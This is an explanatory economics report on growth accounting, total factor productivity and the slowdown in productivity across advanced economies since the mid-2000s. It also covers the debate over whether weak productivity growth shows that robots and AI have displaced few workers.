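# Slow productivity growth in advanced economies and what it says about disruption by technology

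## What total factor productivity measures and why it enters the debate about jobs

Productivity is the amount an economy produces relative to the work, machinery and other inputs it uses. It has grown slowly in most advanced economies since the mid-2000s, while smartphones, cloud computing and then artificial intelligence (AI) spread. In the United States, which has the highest overall level of productivity, the broadest measure rose only 2% between 2007 and 2019, compared with 14% over the previous twelve years, according to *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies* (Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic, 2024).

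Some economists take this slow productivity growth as evidence that machines and software cannot be replacing many people. Others think that many workers can lose out while the productivity figures barely move. Much of the disagreement is about what those figures measure.

### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is the quantity of goods and services an economy produces, adjusted for price changes, divided by total hours worked. *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook, lists many reasons why it can rise, including better technology, more skilled workers, better management, larger scale and more equipment. A warehouse worker who gets a forklift moves more pallets an hour, so labour productivity rises even though forklifts are an old invention.

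Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labour and capital combined. If a warehouse adds a forklift and the value of the extra pallets moved only matches the cost of the forklift, TFP does not change. If rearranging the shelves lets the same worker and forklift move more pallets, TFP rises. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls this measure multifactor productivity.

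Published series differ in how much of the economy they cover. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves government out of its TFP figures because national accountants estimate government output mainly from staff pay, a method that can show little or no productivity growth. Fernald and his co-authors also leave out education, health and real estate, where comparisons between countries are poor. Their figures therefore cannot be used to judge whether software is replacing staff in schools or hospitals.

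### The growth-accounting identity

Economists separate the sources of growth with growth accounting, a method that Robert Solow set out in 1957. It starts from a production function, Y = A × f(K, L), in which output Y depends on capital K and labour L, and A scales the result. If A rises by 1%, the same machines and people produce 1% more. Output growth equals the growth of A plus a contribution from each input, which is the input's growth rate multiplied by the percentage by which output rises when that input increases by 1%.

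Nobody observes those responses directly, so Solow replaced them with shares of income. If markets are competitive and firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, capital's share of income equals the response of output to capital, and labour's share equals the response to labour. If doubling every input also doubles output, the two shares sum to one. The result is the identity

output growth = α × capital growth + (1 − α) × (hours growth + labour-composition growth) + TFP growth

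where α is capital's share of income and 1 − α is labour's. Statisticians have figures for everything except the last term, and they obtain TFP growth by subtraction.

Labour composition adjusts for who is doing the work by weighting hours by pay, so an hour of a dentist's time counts for more than an hour of a cashier's. Fernald (2014), in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, explains that without this correction TFP would seem to improve in recessions, because less skilled workers are the most likely to lose their jobs and the average skill of those still working goes up. Capital is weighted in a similar way. A dollar's worth of computers counts for more than a dollar's worth of office buildings because a computer lasts three or four years and a building perhaps fifty, so the computers have to deliver more service each year.

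Suppose output grows 3% in a year, hours worked grow 1% and capital grows 4%. Capital's share of income is one third, and the composition of labour does not change. Capital then contributes 1.33 percentage points of output growth (a third of 4) and labour contributes 0.67 (two thirds of 1). Together they account for 2 of the 3 points, and the remaining 1 point is TFP growth. Labour productivity grows about 2%, which is output growth minus growth in hours.

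Subtracting hours growth from both sides of the identity breaks that 2% into its parts:

labour productivity growth = α × (capital growth − hours growth) + (1 − α) × labour-composition growth + TFP growth

The first term is capital deepening, the growth in capital per hour of work. In the example, capital per hour grows 3%, and a third of that is 1 percentage point, or half of labour productivity growth. TFP accounts for the other half. Labour productivity and TFP can grow at different rates for years. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds that US labour productivity has recently grown faster than TFP, while businesses have invested heavily in data centres and AI software.

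Capital deepening includes both machines that help workers and machines that replace them, and the accounts do not separate the two. It can also rise without new investment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity Release Technical Notes* point out that hours change more than capital over short periods, so layoffs in a recession leave more capital per remaining hour. Over longer periods, according to the same notes, firms substitute equipment for people when wages rise relative to the price of equipment, which bears more directly on the debate about jobs.

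### Measuring capital against output

The even split in the example depends on a choice about how to treat capital. Firms buy machines partly because technology has improved and made the machines worth having, so part of what appears as capital deepening is a consequence of TFP growth. For this reason Fernald and colleagues measure capital relative to output instead of hours:

labour productivity growth = α/(1 − α) × (capital growth − output growth) + labour-composition growth + TFP growth/(1 − α)

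This rearranges the same identity. One subtracts α × output growth from both sides, divides by labour's share and then subtracts hours growth. In the example, α/(1 − α) is one half and capital grows 1 point faster than output, so the capital term is 0.5. The TFP term is 1% divided by two thirds, or 1.5. The sum is again 2, but TFP now accounts for three quarters of it.

| Contribution to labour productivity growth (percentage points) | Capital relative to hours | Capital relative to output |
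|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Labour composition | 0 | 0 |
| TFP | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The difference matters most when growth slows. In Solow's growth model, capital in the long run grows as fast as output, and all growth in output per hour traces back to TFP. With TFP growth of 1% a year and the same shares as before, output per hour grows 1.5%, with 1 point coming directly from TFP and half a point from the capital firms add as the economy expands. If TFP growth halves to 0.5%, growth in output per hour falls to 0.75%. In the standard form, a third of that fall appears as weaker capital deepening. Firms have still invested as much as the slower-growing economy called for, but a reader could mistake the weaker capital deepening for a failure to invest. In the capital-output form, the whole fall appears as slower TFP growth. A drop in capital relative to output would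 suggest that something else, such as tight credit or unusual uncertainty, had held investment back.

Causation could also run from investment to TFP. If new techniques come built into new machines, firms that delay buying the machines also delay adopting the techniques. Fernald and colleagues cite a rough calculation in which this effect is too small to explain much of the slowdown after 2007, though they accept that other growth models could give a different answer. Their form is better for finding where a slowdown started, but the standard form is still useful for questions about automation because it includes capital per hour of work directly.

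### What the residual contains

TFP is what remains after subtraction, so it includes every influence on output that the input figures miss, along with every error in those figures. Charles Hulten's essay *Total Factor Productivity* (2000) describes it as a "measure of our ignorance".

TFP growth equals technological progress, the part most people have in mind, only under Solow's assumptions and if all firms face the same wages and capital costs. When firms have market power and charge well above cost, income shares no longer match how much output responds to each input, and the mismatch ends up in TFP. TFP also includes better management, gains from larger scale and the know-how that people pick up on the job. The OECD's TFP figures also include some of the improvement in workers' skills because their measure of labour input counts every hour alike, as the OECD's *Productivity patterns across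 industries* explains.

TFP for a whole economy also changes when labour and capital move between firms, even if no firm changes the way it works. In Italy and Spain, the usual examples, measured TFP fell almost continuously from 1995, although firms had not lost their know-how. According to research cited by Fernald and colleagues, the euro brought cheap capital to southern Europe, and flawed financial markets channelled too much of it to the wrong firms, which lowered average efficiency.

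Measurement error in TFP can be large. The 2009 version of EU KLEMS, the database from which most comparisons of European industries start, shows German capital input growing 3.4% a year between 1995 and 2007 and TFP growing 0.7%. The 2021 version shows 1.8% and 1.1% for the same period. The United Kingdom had a larger revision in 2021, when its statisticians began adjusting separately for changes in the prices of what firms buy and what they sell. Estimated annual TFP growth from 1997 to 2020 rose from 1.1% to 2.9% in manufacturing and fell from 0.7% to −0.4% in wholesale and retail trade, but hardly changed for the whole market sector (0.5% to 0.6%). A gap of a few tenths of a point between two countries therefore means little, and figures for single industries are less reliable than national ones. Fernald and colleagues judge that the slowdown since the mid-2000s is real despite these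 problems.

The residual also moves with the business cycle. Firms keep staff through a slump because hiring and training replacements is expensive. The OECD reports that value added in German manufacturing fell by about 3% over 2023–24, while hours fell by only 1%. Measured efficiency drops in such a period even though firms' methods have not got worse, and it recovers when orders return. Economists use the term "utilisation" for how intensively firms use their existing staff and machines.

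### How the San Francisco Fed removes utilisation

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a quarterly American TFP series that removes this effect, using a method from *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (Basu, Fernald and Kimball, 2004). No statistics show how hard people work in an hour or how much of the week a machine runs, but hours per worker are easy to observe. A firm that wants to keep its costs down adjusts all three together. When orders rise, for example, it asks staff to work longer and harder and runs its equipment for more of the week. Growth in hours per worker can therefore stand in for changes in effort and machine use. Fernald filters out drifts in quarterly hours per worker that are slower than eight years, then applies the estimated strength of this link in each industry. He averages the results across industries and subtracts that average from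 TFP growth.

The correction can change the sign of measured TFP growth. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts raw TFP growth at 1.1% and adjusted growth at −0.42%. In each of the last two of those quarters, the adjusted series fell at an annual rate of more than 2%, but American businesses were almost certainly not losing technology that fast. Single quarters are noisy, and the adjusted series still includes the effects of market power and of reallocation between industries, because the detailed data needed to remove them are not available quarterly.

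Basu and colleagues removed those effects from annual data and found that in the year when technology improves, hours worked fall and output hardly changes. Hours recover within about two years, and output then rises strongly. Their favoured explanation is that firms are slow to cut prices, so they sell roughly the same quantity and need fewer people to make it. Firms also use their remaining staff and machines less intensively at first, so raw TFP initially rises by less than technology does. But Lawrence Christiano and two co-authors, using a different statistical method, concluded that hours rise straight away. If Basu and colleagues are right, raw TFP understates technological progress during the period when that progress reduces work. Output per hour would still rise, because output holds steady while hours fall.

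### Disruption and the inference in dispute

Displacement is the loss of workers' tasks or jobs to machines or software. Disruption covers displacement and the changes that follow from it: a different mix of occupations and industries, lower wages for some workers, or a smaller share of national income going to labour.

Growth accounting measures little of this directly. Total hours are a net figure, so they stay the same when a typist loses one job and finds another in a care home. Growth accounting uses wages and labour's share of income as weights for adding up the inputs, so a fall in labour's share changes the weights but is not recorded as a loss to anyone.

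Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so it rises when the same output takes fewer hours. Some argue that if machines replaced workers on a large scale, the economy would need far fewer hours for the same output and productivity would jump. They infer that where it has not jumped, machines cannot have replaced many workers, though economists dispute this. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics applied this test to AI in a January 2026 briefing.

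Labour productivity and TFP can give different results on such a test. Suppose firms install machines, cut hours by 3% and produce as much as before. Labour productivity rises 3%. If the change took 6% more capital, and capital's share is again one third, the extra capital adds 2 points to combined inputs and the lost hours subtract 2, so TFP does not change. If it took only 3% more capital, TFP rises 1%. The same amount of displacement can therefore occur with quite different TFP figures, depending on how much capital it took to replace the workers.

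The calculation also assumes that the people who lost those hours do not find other work. If they do, total hours do not fall, and the effect on output per hour depends on how much they produce in their new jobs. The OECD notes that aggregate productivity growth can weaken when a rising share of hours goes to low-productivity industries such as hotels and restaurants.

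## The record since the 1980s in the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom and Japan

The argument that slow productivity growth means few lost jobs depends on how slow the growth has been, in which countries and since when. Fernald and colleagues provide the longest comparison, covering the market economies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy and Spain over three periods before the Covid-19 pandemic: 1980–95, 1995–2007 and 2007–19.

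### Growth before and after 2007

Until 1995 output per hour grew at much the same pace in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Between 1995 and 2007 growth sped up in the United States and the United Kingdom, slowed in Germany and France, and slowed sharply in Italy and Spain. Since the mid-2000s it has been slow in all six countries, although Spain's growth was faster after 2007 than before.

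In every country except Italy and Spain, TFP grew faster in 1995–2007 than in the periods before and after. On these figures, Germany and France had a TFP boom comparable to the boom that computers and the internet brought to American productivity. Many economists had concluded that Europe missed out. Growth in output per hour still slowed in Germany and France because other contributions to it shrank. The main reason in Germany was slower growth of capital relative to output, and in France it was a smaller improvement in the skills and experience of the workforce.

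The boom then ended. American TFP had risen 14% over twelve years, or about 1.1% a year, but rose only 2% over the next twelve, or less than 0.2% a year. German TFP went from healthy growth to almost none, and TFP fell in the United Kingdom and France. In Italy and Spain, it had been falling since 1995 and now fell slightly faster. Their average TFP dropped from 85% of the American level in 1995 to 70% in 2018.

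The dividing year of 2007 fits Europe better than the United States, where the slowdown began before the financial crisis. American TFP grew more slowly between the end of 2004 and the end of 2007 than it did over the following twelve years, and statistical tests for a change in trend date the slowdown to between the end of 2004 and early 2006. The 1.1% average for 1995–2007 therefore includes about three slow years and understates growth at the height of the boom.

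In Europe, such tests rarely find a clear break unless the researcher picks the year in advance. When that year is 2007, they find a strong break for France and the United Kingdom. They find no break in European TFP relative to the American level, which suggests that these countries slowed roughly in step with the United States. The timing is important to the dispute over what caused the slowdown.

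Productivity growth has been slow since the mid-2000s both in manufacturing, which is about a quarter of the market economy, and in market services such as retail, finance and consulting, which make up 57%. Much of the office work that software might replace is in market services, so anyone making an argument about displacement has to account for the slowdown there as well as in factories. The United States also does not lead in every sector, since German TFP in market services was above the American level in most years.

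Output per hour jumped in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area in 2020. Much of the jump came from the recession, which, as recessions usually do, raised capital per hour and the average skill of people still in work. Capital per hour rose especially sharply because hotels and restaurants, which use little capital, shut down. Both effects later reversed, and by the autumn of 2022 American total factor productivity was roughly back on its slow pre-pandemic trend, although some commentators had thought the pandemic had pushed firms into permanently better, more digital ways of working.

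### Why TFP accounts for the whole slowdown

Fernald and colleagues write that TFP growth "more than explains" the slowdown after 2007. This is possible because their growth accounting measures capital relative to output. On that basis, capital and labour composition together contributed at least as much to growth in output per hour after 2007 as before in every country they study. If growth in output per hour falls by 1 percentage point a year while their combined contribution rises by 0.2 points, for example, the contribution of TFP must have fallen by 1.2 points, which is more than the whole slowdown.

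This conflicts with a common explanation that firms stopped investing after the financial crisis and left their workers short of equipment. Investment did fall sharply in many countries, but production depends on the whole stock of capital, which firms build up over decades, so a few years of weak investment change it only slowly. Output also grew slowly, and in most countries capital relative to output contributed more to productivity growth after 2007 than before.

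In *The UK Productivity "Puzzle" in an International Comparative Perspective* (2022), Fernald and Inklaar examined investment rates and firms' returns on capital. They found no sign that firms had changed how they invest beyond what slower growth itself would cause.

The standard form of growth accounting, which measures capital per hour of work, attributes more of the slowdown to capital than the capital-output form does. The United Kingdom is the hardest case for the TFP explanation because capital's contribution fell more there than in any of the other countries. The annual contribution of capital per hour was 0.7 points lower after 2007 than before, but that of TFP was 1.6 points lower, so TFP accounts for most of the slowdown even in the standard form. Jagjit Chadha and Issam Samiri compared the two forms on British data and found that capital explains about a third of the slowdown in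 the standard form and none of it in the capital-output form.

The British capital figures are also weak evidence against the view that firms were replacing workers with machines at a growing rate. If they had been, capital per hour should have contributed more to productivity growth, but it contributed less. The evidence is weak because cheap software can take over a clerk's work while adding very little to the capital stock.

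### The OECD's record to 2025

The OECD's *Compendium of Productivity Indicators 2026* covers more countries and more recent years. Its main measure is GDP per hour worked in the whole economy, including the schools, hospitals and government offices that Fernald and colleagues leave out. In the median OECD country, this grew by 2.0% a year in 2001–07, 1.0% in 2008–19 and 0.8% in 2020–24. The chapter's summary gives 1.8% for 2001–07, but the slowdown is large with either figure.

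The OECD estimates that GDP per hour worked in the major OECD economies would have been 10–12% higher in 2024, or $9 to $11 at 2015 prices, if it had kept growing at its pre-2007 pace. The summary of the OECD chapter gives a wider range of 10–20%. Compounding the median growth rates produces a gap of about 19%, although the median country is not the same one in each period. The 10–12% figure is therefore best read as an estimate for the large economies, and it may be too low for a typical OECD member.

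The OECD also publishes growth accounts for 21 countries. In the latest year, which is 2024 for most of them, median GDP growth was 1.2%, compared with an average of 2% in 2000–19. TFP subtracted from GDP growth in 14 countries, but these figures are not adjusted for utilisation, so a single negative year does not mean that technology went backwards. Extra hours of work were the main source of growth in 18 countries, which would be unusual if those economies were shedding labour on a large scale.

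In 2023, the latest year for the United States in these accounts, labour and TFP each contributed about 1.1 points to growth, and capital contributed 0.7. The OECD reports a TFP contribution of 1.1 points for Japan, but this probably refers to a year before 2024, because Japanese output per hour fell 1.3% in 2024.

Over the longer run, Japan and the European Union have both fallen behind the United States. American output per hour rose by 1.8% a year between 1995 and 2024, compared with 1.1% in the EU and in Japan. EU output per hour fell from roughly 90% of the American level in 2000 to 75% in 2024, and Japan's fell from 73% to 62%. Japan's relative decline began early. Gilbert Cette, John Fernald and Benoît Mojon found in *The pre-Great Recession slowdown in productivity* (2016) that Japan's TFP growth fell sharply relative to that of the United States between 1995 and 2007, as did Italy's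 and Spain's.

The EU's decline is compatible with the finding by Fernald and colleagues that Germany and the United Kingdom have roughly kept their positions relative to the United States since 2007. The EU average includes Italy and Spain and excludes the United Kingdom. It also covers the whole economy and runs to 2024, after several years in which American output per hour grew much faster than Europe's.

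Productivity growth was uneven in 2024. According to the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026), the Compendium's opening chapter, output per hour rose by 2.2% in the United States and 0.4% in France. It fell by 0.4% in Germany, 0.7% in the United Kingdom, 1.3% in Japan and 1.4% in Italy. Only 11 OECD countries exceeded their own average for 2010–19, when growth was already weak.

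In the OECD's early estimates for 2025, productivity growth rose from 0.2% to 1.4% in the EU and eased from 2.2% to 1.7% in the United States. The OECD's nowcast for Japan, an estimate from partial and more timely data, is about 1.3%, which would do little more than reverse the country's loss in 2024. Whether technology caused the stronger American figures since 2023 is disputed.

### The euro area and the United Kingdom in late 2026

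European growth in output per hour has stayed modest. Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026) reports that euro-area GDP was 1.3% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and hours worked were 0.5% higher, so output per hour grew by about 0.8%. In the EU as a whole, GDP rose 1.5% and hours worked 0.5%, so output per hour grew by about 1.0%. A year earlier, it grew by 0.6% in the euro area and 0.9% in the EU, according to the news agency EFA News, which cited Eurostat.

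The United Kingdom's recent productivity record has changed because the Office for National Statistics (ONS) changed how it counts hours worked. For many years it relied on the Labour Force Survey, which asks people how long they worked. Taylor (2026) explains in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* that this approach increasingly overestimated average hours and so underestimated growth in output per hour.

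The ONS's *Component approach to measuring labour productivity, UK*, published in September 2026, sets out the new method. The method builds up total hours from separate estimates of jobs and of hours per job, using business surveys and administrative records as well as household surveys. It adjusts for holidays, sickness and overtime, and ties the result to what employers report. Total hours in 2024 were 11.1% above their 1997–2007 average on the new method, compared with 18.5% on the old one.

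Estimates of output did not change, so the lower estimates of hours worked raise output per hour. Growth in UK output per hour between 2009 and 2019 was revised up from 0.7% to 1.3% a year. The Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026) starts from 2007, which includes the collapse in output during the financial crisis. On that basis, the revision doubled growth from 0.5% to 1.0% a year and moved the United Kingdom from second worst to second best in the G7 group of large rich economies.

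The revision hardly changed growth in output per job, which slowed from 1.7% a year in 1997–2007 to about 1.0% in 2009–19 on the new method, and from 1.9% to about 1.0% on the old. The difference comes from hours worked. The Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, calculates that average weekly hours fell by about 5% between 2007 and 2024, whereas the old figures showed a 1% rise. It also points out that the revision does not change incomes or wages. Output per hour is still 10% higher in France and 20% higher in Germany than in Britain, so Britain must have fallen behind them earlier than most people had assumed.

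The choice of labour data also affects measured productivity growth in the latest years. Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026), in *UK national productivity trends*, found that output per worker rose by 0.3% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 using the Labour Force Survey, but by 2.8% using payroll tax records. They attribute the gap to problems with the survey's sample, which worsened during and after the pandemic. The OECD compiled its figure of −0.7% for growth in British output per hour in 2024 before the ONS introduced the new method.

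The ONS's *Labour productivity, UK* (2026) reports that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.5% higher than a year earlier. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, break this down into a 2.0% rise in output and a 0.5% fall in hours. They also put output per hour 8.8% above its 2019 level. That is roughly 1.2% a year over about seven years, close to the revised rate for 2009–19, so strong recent growth has not yet raised the British average above its earlier pace. Annual growth has also been erratic, at 4.1% in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.6% in the fourth.

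The table lists the main growth rates. TFP and output per hour are different measures, so figures can be compared within a row but not between a TFP row and an output-per-hour row.

| Country and measure | Up to 2007 (% a year) | 2007–19 (% a year) | Since 2019 (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, market-economy TFP | 1.1 (1995–2007) | 0.2 | – | Fernald and colleagues |
| Germany, market-economy TFP | 1.1 (1995–2007) | just above 0 | – | Fernald and colleagues |
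| France, market-economy TFP | 0.9 (1995–2007) | below 0 (to 2018) | – | Fernald and colleagues |
| United Kingdom, market-economy TFP, old hours data | 1.5 (1995–2007) | below 0 | – | Fernald and colleagues |
| United Kingdom, output per hour, new hours data | – | 1.0 | 2.5 (year to Q3 2026) | Resolution Foundation; ONS |
| United States, output per hour | 2.3 (2000–07) | below 1.1 (2010–19) | 2.2 (2024), 1.7 (2025) | OECD |
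| European Union, output per hour | – | 1.2 (2010–19) | 0.2 (2024), 1.4 (2025) | OECD |
| Euro area, output per hour | – | – | 0.8 (year to Q3 2026) | calculated from Eurostat |
| Japan, output per hour | – | – | −1.3 (2024), 1.3 (2025, nowcast) | OECD |
| Median OECD country, output per hour | 2.0 (2001–07) | 1.0 (2008–19) | 0.8 a year (2020–24) | OECD |

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

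The British revision is a reason for caution about the other figures, and researchers have known about several similar problems for years. Four institutes have run the EU KLEMS database in turn, and each chose its own methods. Fernald and colleagues compared TFP growth for 1995–2007 across its versions and found differences of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points a year for the same country. They excluded the 2019 version because its figures were so much higher that they doubted the method had been applied reliably.

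Differences of that size are enough to change which countries appear to have done well. American TFP grew half a percentage point a year faster than German TFP in the 2009 version, but only 0.2 points faster in the 2021 version. Much of the evidence that Europe missed the computer boom came from the early versions. The newer evidence that Germany and France took part in it is also uncertain, because the 2021 version starts in 1995 and Fernald and colleagues had to join it to the 2012 version for earlier years.

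The evidence for the slowdown after 2007 is stronger. Annual TFP growth in the United States fell by about 0.9 percentage points, at least twice the typical difference between versions, and the American figures come from a consistent official series that does not depend on EU KLEMS.

The way statisticians adjust for prices can also distort measured output. Suppose a bakery sells bread for £100 and buys flour for £40, so its value added is £60. The price of flour then rises by 10%, while the price of bread and the quantities of both stay the same. Value added in cash falls to £56. Under single deflation, statisticians adjust this figure only for the price of bread, which has not changed, so they record a 7% fall in real output. Under double deflation, they adjust the bread and the flour separately and correctly record no change.

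Britain's switch to double deflation in 2021 sharply raised estimated TFP growth in manufacturing and turned it negative in several service industries. The estimate for 1997–2020 fell from 0.8% to −0.3% in finance and from 1.6% to −0.2% in professional services. In telecoms and information it rose from 2.8% to 7.8%, mainly because the ONS also adopted a new price index for that industry.

The ONS did not extend the new method to earlier decades, so it is unclear whether TFP growth in British manufacturing rose or fell after 1997. By the old method, it fell from 1.9% a year in 1970–97 to 1.1% in later years. If the new method is used only for the later years, growth rose from 1.9% to 2.9%.

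TFP growth in the British market sector as a whole slowed from 1.2% a year in 1970–97 to 0.5% or 0.6% afterwards, depending on the method. Double deflation shifts growth between industries but barely changes the national total, because statisticians can measure total GDP from spending on final goods and services. It is much less certain whether software raised productivity in British banks or law firms, because the method can determine whether measured productivity rose or fell.

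GDP can greatly overstate what people in a country produce, as it does in Ireland. Large technology and drug companies hold patents and other intellectual property in Irish subsidiaries, and Irish GDP includes the revenue they book there. The OECD puts Irish GDP per hour at $135.7 in 2024, compared with $84.1 in the United States. Ireland's statistics office also publishes modified gross national income, which removes most of these effects and was 57% of GDP in 2024. Applying that ratio to GDP per hour gives about $77, which is below the American level.

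Irish GDP figures also distort European averages. Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% in the euro area and by 0.5% in the EU* (2026) shows Irish GDP falling by 7.8% in the first quarter of 2026, then rising by 10.2% and 5.5% in the next two. Eurostat later raised the last figure to 5.9%. Ireland produces less than 4% of the euro area's GDP, but a 5.9% rise adds about 0.2 percentage points to the euro area's growth, roughly half of the total for that quarter. Ireland also had the EU's fastest growth in output per hour in 2025, so some of the EU's apparent acceleration in productivity that year probably reflects company accounting.

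Comparing levels of productivity between countries is harder than comparing growth, because it requires converting euros and yen into dollars. Economists use purchasing power parities, which are exchange rates based on what the same goods cost in each country. They can take the price comparison from one year and extend it to other years using each country's growth, or use a new price comparison for each year. For rich countries, the results typically differ by 10–15%.

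France is an extreme example. When the comparison is redone for each year, French TFP reaches 123% of the American level in 2002. Fixing the comparison in 2002 would put France ahead of the United States throughout 1985–2019, while fixing it in 1997 puts France behind by 2019. The OECD therefore treats the American lead over the EU and Japan as secure but its exact size as uncertain. The EU's fall from 90% to 75% of the American level is better evidence of slower growth than of the size of the current gap.

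Fernald and colleagues conclude that a few findings hold up despite all this. The United States has the highest TFP in the market economy overall, and it probably had a modest advantage in TFP growth between 1995 and the financial crisis. TFP growth fell across the advanced economies after the mid-2000s. They also think neither free digital goods nor unmeasured intangible investment is likely to explain all of the slowdown, though other economists attribute more of it to mismeasurement.

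These conclusions predate the ONS's revision of British hours, which lowers growth in hours between 2007 and 2019 by about 0.5 points a year and leaves output unchanged. If labour's share of income is two thirds, the revision raises TFP growth for those years by about 0.3 points, which may be enough to turn the British figure from slightly negative to positive. But on the old figures TFP growth fell by 1.6 points after 2007, so a fall of about 1.3 points remains if the revision did not much change growth in hours before 2007. This rough calculation applies a revision for the whole economy to figures for the market sector, and the ONS will not publish revised figures by industry until early 2027.

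## The view that slow productivity growth rules out large-scale displacement

In most rich countries output per hour has grown much more slowly since the mid-2000s than before, even after the statistical revisions. Some economists conclude that machines cannot have taken over many people's work. Their argument has four steps:

1. When machines replace workers, the economy gets the same output from fewer hours of human work.
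2. More output per hour is what labour productivity growth means.
3. Labour productivity has grown slowly.
4. So machines have replaced few workers.

The argument works better with labour productivity than with TFP, which can stay flat while machines replace workers.

### Robots and weak productivity in the 2010s

Dean Baker made this argument about robots in a 2017 commentary for CEPR, the Washington think tank he co-founded. He was responding to a new and heavily publicised study by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that linked industrial robots to job losses. If robots were having a large effect on jobs, Baker wrote, productivity growth should be "going through the roof". American output per hour had instead grown by less than 1.0% a year over the previous decade, compared with 3.0% a year in 1995–2005 and in 1947–73. In manufacturing, which uses the most robots, it had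 grown by less than 0.2% a year over the previous four years, even though firms were installing about 22,000 robots a year, up from a peak of around 16,000 before the 2008 recession.

If each of those 22,000 robots replaced five workers, they would have replaced 110,000 workers a year. American factories then employed about 12 million people, so this would have raised manufacturing output per hour by about 0.9% a year. Measured growth was below 0.2%, so everything else in factories would have had to lower productivity by at least 0.7% a year. That is possible but seems unlikely, so Baker's argument has some force for manufacturing. In the whole economy, though, 110,000 people are less than 0.1% of workers, and the effect would be too small to detect in the national figures.

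Acemoglu and Restrepo's own estimate was smaller still. They calculated that robots reduced US employment by between 360,000 and 670,000 jobs from 1990 to 2007. In *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017), Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns on wages, point out that even the upper figure is only about 40,000 jobs a year. That is roughly 0.03% of American employment, so slow national productivity growth is not evidence against the estimate. It is evidence against the newspaper stories of a "robot apocalypse", which both Baker and the institute were mainly criticizing.

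Mishel and Bivens added investment to the argument. Firms that automate have to buy machines or software, so a surge in automation should leave "footprints" in capital spending as well as in productivity. They used data that John Fernald compiled and found slower growth in every series. Mishel and Heidi Shierholz explain in the Economic Policy Institute's *Robots, or automation, are not the problem* that the hardware in these data is mainly computers and communications equipment.

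| Average annual growth in the United States (%) | 1947–73 | 1973–95 | 1995–2002 | 2002–07 | 2007–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| All capital | 3.9 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| IT hardware | 10.6 | 12.9 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Software | – | 16.4 | 16.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

These figures are good evidence that automation was not speeding up, which is what Mishel and Bivens chiefly wanted to show, but weaker evidence about how much displacement was occurring. Hardware and software still grew by more than 4% a year after 2007, much faster than capital as a whole, so American businesses were still becoming more computerised, only more slowly. If machines replace workers at a constant rate for decades, productivity growth also stays constant rather than surging.

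Slower TFP growth caused part of the fall in investment, so counting the two as fully independent evidence gives the slowdown too much weight.

Mishel and Bivens deny that automation has raised overall joblessness or held down wages in general, though they don't dispute that it has displaced people in particular occupations and industries. Cheaper goods leave consumers with money to spend on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. Farming's share of American workers fell from around half in 1880 to 20% in 1940 without a matching rise in unemployment. They also note that typical wages, productivity and investment all grew fastest in 1947–73 and the late 1990s. This evidence suggests that faster automation would not necessarily have been bad for workers, so their case rests only partly on the absence of a surge in productivity.

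### The same test applied to AI

In a later Economic Policy Institute paper on AI, *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) again treat productivity growth as the usual measure of technological progress. Oxford Economics gives the most direct recent statement of the test in *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026). The firm's economists write that if AI were already replacing labour at scale, productivity growth should be accelerating, and "generally, it isn't". They conclude that companies do not appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale.

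*AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Oxford Economics' other evidence. The recruiting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the reasons American employers give for job cuts. Employers cited AI for nearly 55,000 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, or 4.5% of the total, and market and economic conditions for 245,000. Oxford Economics suspects that some firms blame AI because investors prefer that explanation to an admission of weak sales or past over-hiring. It also attributes the rise in American graduate unemployment, which peaked at 5.5% in March 2025, mainly to the business cycle and a growing supply of graduates.

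Baker still holds the view he held in 2017. In *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, Baker (2026) writes that rapid productivity gains are "what AI-caused job loss means", and doubts that either is coming. In an August 2026 interview with The Real News, he said the highest credible estimate he had seen of AI's effect on productivity growth was half a percentage point a year. He contrasted that with about one and a half points a year during the 1990s internet boom, which closed many small shops but did not cause mass unemployment.

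Baker's comparison with the internet points to a limit of the test, since fast productivity growth does not show that workers are losing out. Baker (2026) writes in *On the Money* that rapid productivity growth and large-scale job loss "do not necessarily go hand-in-hand". Fast growth in output per hour is therefore at most a necessary sign of large-scale replacement.

Faster productivity growth is not enough to show that machines are displacing workers. If it were, the EU's faster productivity growth in 2025 would mean that machines had replaced an extra 1% or so of its workers within a year. Recovery from a poor 2024 and the effect of Irish company accounts on the figures are much more likely explanations.

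### What replacing 2% of workers would do to output per hour

In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers, all working the same hours, produce 100 units of output. In one year, machines take over the work of two of them, and output stays at 100. If those two find no other work, the remaining 98 produce what 100 did, and output per hour rises by about 2%.

If both find new jobs and produce one unit each, as the average worker did before, output rises to 102 and hours return to their original level, so output per hour is again up by about 2%. The think tank ITIF, which favours faster automation, also argues in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* that making the same output with less labour raises productivity, and that the workers this frees then add to output elsewhere.

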